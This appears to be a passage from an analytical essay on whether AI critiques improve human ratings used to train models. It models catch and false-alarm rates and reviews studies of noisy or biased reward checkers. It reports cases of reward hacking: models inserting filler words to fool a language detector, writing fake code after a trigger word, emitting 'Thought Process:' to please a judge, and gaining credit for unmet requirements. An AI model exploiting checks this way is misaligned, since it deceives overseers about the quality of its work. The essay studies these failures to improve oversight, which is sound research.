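The case for training models on assisted ratings assumes that critiques help raters catch more flaws, that catching more flaws makes their ratings more accurate, and that more accurate ratings train better models. McAleese and colleagues wanted to test all of this at once by training models on ratings made with and without critiques and comparing the code those models wrote. That was too expensive, so they assumed that helping contractors catch more bugs would lead to a better model.

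The weak premise is that AI critique makes ratings more accurate. It does when it helps raters catch more flaws in flawed answers, but it also makes ratings of sound answers less accurate when raters accept false complaints, and a model trained on the ratings learns from both.

### The reward for being right

Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 if the rater has no complaint and 0 otherwise. Clean answers then earn 1 − F on average and flawed answers 1 − H, where H is the catch rate and F the false alarm rate. The model's incentive to avoid flaws is the difference:

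(1 − F) − (1 − H) = H − F

The table gives this gap for the hypothetical rater from the earlier examples, who has a d′ of 1 when working alone.

| | H | F | H − F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 50% | 16% | 34 points |
| General loosening | 84% | 50% | 34 points |
| Selective loosening, critic knows nothing | 69% | 35% | 34 points |
| Selective loosening, critic is informative | 77% | 26% | 51 points |
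| Checking | 77% | 16% | 61 points |

The uninformative critic raises the catch rate by 19 points but doesn't change the AI's incentive to produce sound work. The informative critic strengthens that incentive because it widens the gap between how often the rater flags flawed work and how often the rater flags sound work, even though the rater never checks a complaint. For training, how well the rater and critic together tell flawed work from sound work therefore matters more than how well the rater does alone.

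The gap also depends on the criterion, so a looser criterion can sometimes help. With a d′ of 1, the gap is widest (38 points) at c = 0. A very reticent rater with c = 1.5 catches 16% of flaws and flags 2% of clean answers, a gap of only 14 points. Loosening that rater's criterion to 0 would nearly triple the gap without improving their judgement. This may be part of how critiques helped OpenAI's contractors, who wrote few comments without them.

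*STORYSUMM*, the only summary experiment that included sound summaries, is less encouraging. Its assisted readers had a gap of about 42 points. The unassisted readers caught far fewer errors, but their gap was probably wider.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) uses a similar measure for oversight methods in general. It scores a method by how much more reward an AI agent gets under it for telling the truth than for deceiving. When the reward is 0 or 1, this score is close to H − F.

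### What the size of the gap does to a model

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how the gap affects training when an automatic checker, such as a set of software tests, accepts or rejects each answer. The model writes several answers to the same problem. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, after dividing by the spread of rewards in the group. If p is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, the simplest version of their result is

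dp/dt = −η × (H − F)/σ × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except the gap is positive, so the model improves if H is greater than F, drifts if they are equal, and gets worse if F is greater.

They tested this by training a small model on 10,239 programming problems while randomly flipping some of the tests' verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt. The table restates their settings as catch rates and false alarm rates.

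| H | F | H − F | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100 points | 20.8% |
| 80% | 10% | 70 points | 18.6% |
| 100% | 70% | 30 points | 16.0% |
| 30% | 0% | 30 points | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 40% | 50% | −10 points | 0.2% |

Of the two checker settings with a gap of 30 points, the one that complained more trained a better model. It rejected every wrong program and most of the right ones, while the other never rejected a right program but missed most of the bugs.

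The formula suggests why the overcritical checker has an advantage, and why that advantage may not last. When most answers are wrong, a checker that rejects nearly everything gives few rewards, so σ is small and each reward has a large effect. Under the formula, learning at the model's starting level is about 2.3 times as fast with the overcritical checker as with the lenient one, but on a problem where only 5% of answers are wrong, it is about 3.7 times as fast with the lenient checker. If this calculation is right, false complaints do more harm as the model improves, but nobody appears to have tested it.

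Rad and colleagues argue that random errors affect only the speed of learning as long as the gap is positive. Halving the gap would double the training time but leave the final result unchanged. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers and found this too optimistic. Random errors also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed, or when training penalizes the model for straying too far from the original, as is common in RLHF. Models also differ in how much error they tolerate. One kept most of its improvement when rewards were flipped on 40% of questions, while another collapsed at 30%.

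### False complaints with a pattern

A model can't learn to avoid random false complaints, because nothing in its answers provokes them. A critic's false complaints probably do follow patterns. Suppose a critic often objects that a program doesn't check its input, even where the input can't be wrong, and raters often accept the objection. Half of all programs lack such a check. The chances of earning the reward might be:

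| | No input check | Needless input check |
|---|---|---|
| Clean program | 52% | 96% |
| Flawed program | 23% | 23% |

On average, raters still report 77% of flawed programs and 26% of clean ones, a gap of 51 percentage points. But if a program has no input check, fixing a real flaw raises its chance of a reward by only 29 points, while adding a needless check to a clean program raises it by 44. The model therefore has a strong incentive to fill its code with unnecessary error handling. The code would still pass its tests, so measuring correctness wouldn't reveal the problem. Trębacz and colleagues warn of this kind of effect at OpenAI, where a model optimised too strongly for an automatic checker's approval may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code.

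Critiques could make raters' mistakes more uniform. Unassisted raters miss different flaws and make different unfounded complaints, and these errors partly cancel out over many ratings. If everyone works with the same critic, they all see the same false complaint, and the reward model can learn it as if it were a rule. Similarly, in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers who had received the same AI review commented on the same lines more often. McAleese and colleagues say their own assumption might fail because critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and consistent new biases in the ratings may make training worse.

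Some experimental evidence shows how much patterns in errors matter, although it comes from arithmetic and automatic checkers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers with a checker that made deliberate mistakes. In one version, the checker rejected correct answers that used a common way of formatting equations. The models stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. In another version, the checker rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other kept its accuracy by inserting repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

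The models therefore changed their behaviour to avoid false complaints, as the programmer with the needless input checks would, but they still learned arithmetic. Misses that followed a pattern did far more damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write imitation code that ended in an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report an accuracy of 0.6% for that model, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate checker. When the trigger word was "Certainly", which can accompany correct work, accuracy stalled at 64.3%.

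This is a serious argument for critique assistance, even when it brings false complaints. Unassisted raters also consistently miss some kinds of flaws. Wen and colleagues' readers approved more wrong answers after RLHF, as one would expect if the model had learned to exploit such misses. A critic that catches these flaws would prevent this. Training might then produce some needless error handling, but that is a much smaller problem than wrong answers that look right.

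The argument has limits, because in arithmetic a model can satisfy the checker and still be correct. But if a critic objected to the only sound way of solving a problem, the model would have to get the answer wrong to avoid the complaint. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the model can't learn anything from it there.

### Learning to satisfy an AI judge

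Models learn to exploit AI judges when the judge's verdict is the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which the judge tended to approve answers that began like a piece of reasoning. After training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The failures can be subtler when the judge scores an answer against a list of requirements. Under a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited requirements that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend under a strong judge.

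These judges worked without a human, and a person would surely reject an empty answer. The medical example is more relevant to assisted ratings, because a rater who can't verify a claim may defer to the critic exactly where the critic is least reliable.

Regularly missing a kind of flaw doesn't always cause trouble in training, because the model has to find the gap first. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined real test suites that accept some faulty programs. Almost half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, but those programs didn't become more common during training in any of three model families. The tests still separated correct programs from faulty ones on average, which is the condition Rad and colleagues identified.

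OpenAI watches for similar behaviour in Codex, where the same model both writes and reviews code. Trębacz and colleagues say there is no clean way to measure whether the model has learned to evade its own checks, so they compare how useful the reviewer's comments are. People changed the code after 46% of comments on code written entirely by Codex and 53% of comments on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. The difference could mean that slightly more of the complaints about Codex's code are invalid, or that people take less care with code they didn't write.

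### When most answers are sound

If raters flag 77% of flawed answers (H) and 26% of sound ones (F), and half of all answers are flawed, about three quarters of the flagged answers are really flawed. If only one answer in twenty is flawed, that share drops to 13%. Out of 1,000 answers, raters would correctly flag about 39 of the 50 flawed ones and wrongly flag 247 of the 950 sound ones. To keep the share at 75%, F would have to fall to about 1.4%.

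Experiments with planted flaws are close to the first case or more extreme. As models improve, ordinary answers move towards the second. The gap H − F doesn't depend on this mix, so a correct answer still gets more reward on average. But the mix determines how much reward the model can gain by avoiding real flaws and how much by avoiding false complaints.

In the earlier example of programs with and without input checks, if half of 1,000 programs are flawed, fixing every flaw would earn the model about 255 more rewards, and adding needless checks to all the clean programs that lack them would earn 110. If only 50 programs are flawed, fixing every flaw would earn about 26, and adding the checks would earn 209. With the same critic and raters, the model would then gain about eight times as much from adding needless checks as from fixing flaws.

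The flaws that remain in a better model's work may also be harder to catch. Gupta and Joshi report that the catch rate of one automatic checker, which had no reference answers, fell from 68% to 17% as the model it was checking became stronger. The checker also rejected 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest quarter. The gap between the catch rate and the false complaint rate can therefore be large on average but much smaller on the problems where the model has most to learn.

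Developers can partly avoid the change in the mix of flawed and sound answers by choosing harder problems. In Rad and colleagues' formula, learning with a perfect checker is fastest on problems the model gets wrong about half the time. A developer who keeps selecting such problems will keep the share of flawed answers near that of the first case. Selecting them is easy where tests can measure how often the model fails, but harder for long reports or large programs, where developers most want help from critics.

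### When a missed flaw costs more

Even a large number of false complaints may be acceptable if a missed flaw is bad enough. A needless input check makes a program slightly longer, while a security hole could expose a company's customers. Let p be the share of answers that are flawed, and let M and A be the costs of a missed flaw and a false complaint. In the simple model, the criterion that minimises the total cost is

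c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (A/M)]

If half of all answers are flawed and missing a flaw is as bad as flagging sound work, the best criterion is 0. It falls below 0 if misses are worse, and rises above 0 if flaws are rare.

In the example where the critic only makes the rater more willing to complain, the catch rate and the false alarm rate each rise by 34 points. If half of the answers are flawed, the change is worthwhile whenever a missed flaw does more harm than a false complaint. If one in twenty is flawed, a missed flaw has to do more than 19 times as much harm. That may well be true of security holes, but it is much less plausible for a clumsy sentence in a summary.

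OpenAI applies this reasoning when it trains models to write code. Trębacz and colleagues say that automatic checks during training should catch as many errors as possible, even if they raise some false alarms. The reviewer that developers see is meant to avoid false alarms, even if it misses some errors. A human rater with a critic falls between the two, because the ratings go into training but a person has to read every complaint first.

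The harm from a false complaint is also harder to estimate in training than in ordinary review. A developer who accepts one wastes an hour or spoils one program, but a model that learns to avoid the complaint repeats the habit in every program it writes. The harm from a missed flaw is harder to estimate for the same reason, so the formula is only as good as the estimates of what the model will learn from each mistake.

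### A second check on complaints

Raters could also continue to flag answers readily if a separate check then reviewed the flagged ones. Suppose this check upholds 95% of the correct rejections and 40% of the wrong ones. The share of flawed answers rejected (H) falls from 77% to 73%, and the share of sound answers rejected (F) falls from 26% to 10%, so the gap between them widens from 51 to 63 points. If one answer in twenty is flawed, 27% of the answers still flagged are flawed, which is twice the share before the second check but still low.

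TinyV, one of the methods that Gupta and Joshi review, works this way but without human raters. Its developers found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by strict matching rules were correct. They had a small language model re-examine only the rejected answers. This improved the trained model's results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. They didn't report how often the second check let wrong answers through.

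A second check can help training without improving overall discrimination. Jin and Chen's filter for code reviews left d′ almost unchanged in Farrag's replication, but it removed far more false alarms than catches, so the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate (H − F) widened by 3.5 points. A filter that withdrew complaints at random would not help, because withdrawing half of them would halve both rates and the gap between them.

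The second check should also work differently from the critic. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading AI judges make such similar mistakes that together they are equivalent to about two independent votes. Running the program, or asking a person who hasn't seen the critique, would probably remove more systematic false complaints than asking a second language model would.

### Training with assisted ratings

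No published experiment appears to have compared a model trained on critique-assisted human ratings with one trained on unassisted ratings. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states more generally that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production. OpenAI's code reviewer is in daily use, but it advises developers, not the raters whose ratings train a model.

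The nearest case is a set of reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). People compared pairs of answers and could consult search engines and language models, but could not let a model decide. They had to check facts with a search engine, and had a language model run code to see whether it was correct. Language models then used these human labels as examples to label far more pairs. The largest of the resulting reward models, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed all earlier open ones on seven benchmarks.

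This shows that people with AI help can contribute to a good training signal. It provides little evidence about critiques, because the help consisted of tools for investigating an answer, not a critic listing its supposed flaws. Most of the training labels also came from language models, and the human labels were used to guide and test them.

No one knows how readily a critic should complain when its critiques feed into training. McAleese and colleagues could make CriticGPT's critiques longer or shorter, but they couldn't say which length would produce the best model. To find out, they would have had to collect separate assisted ratings for each length and train a model on each set, which they considered prohibitively expensive.
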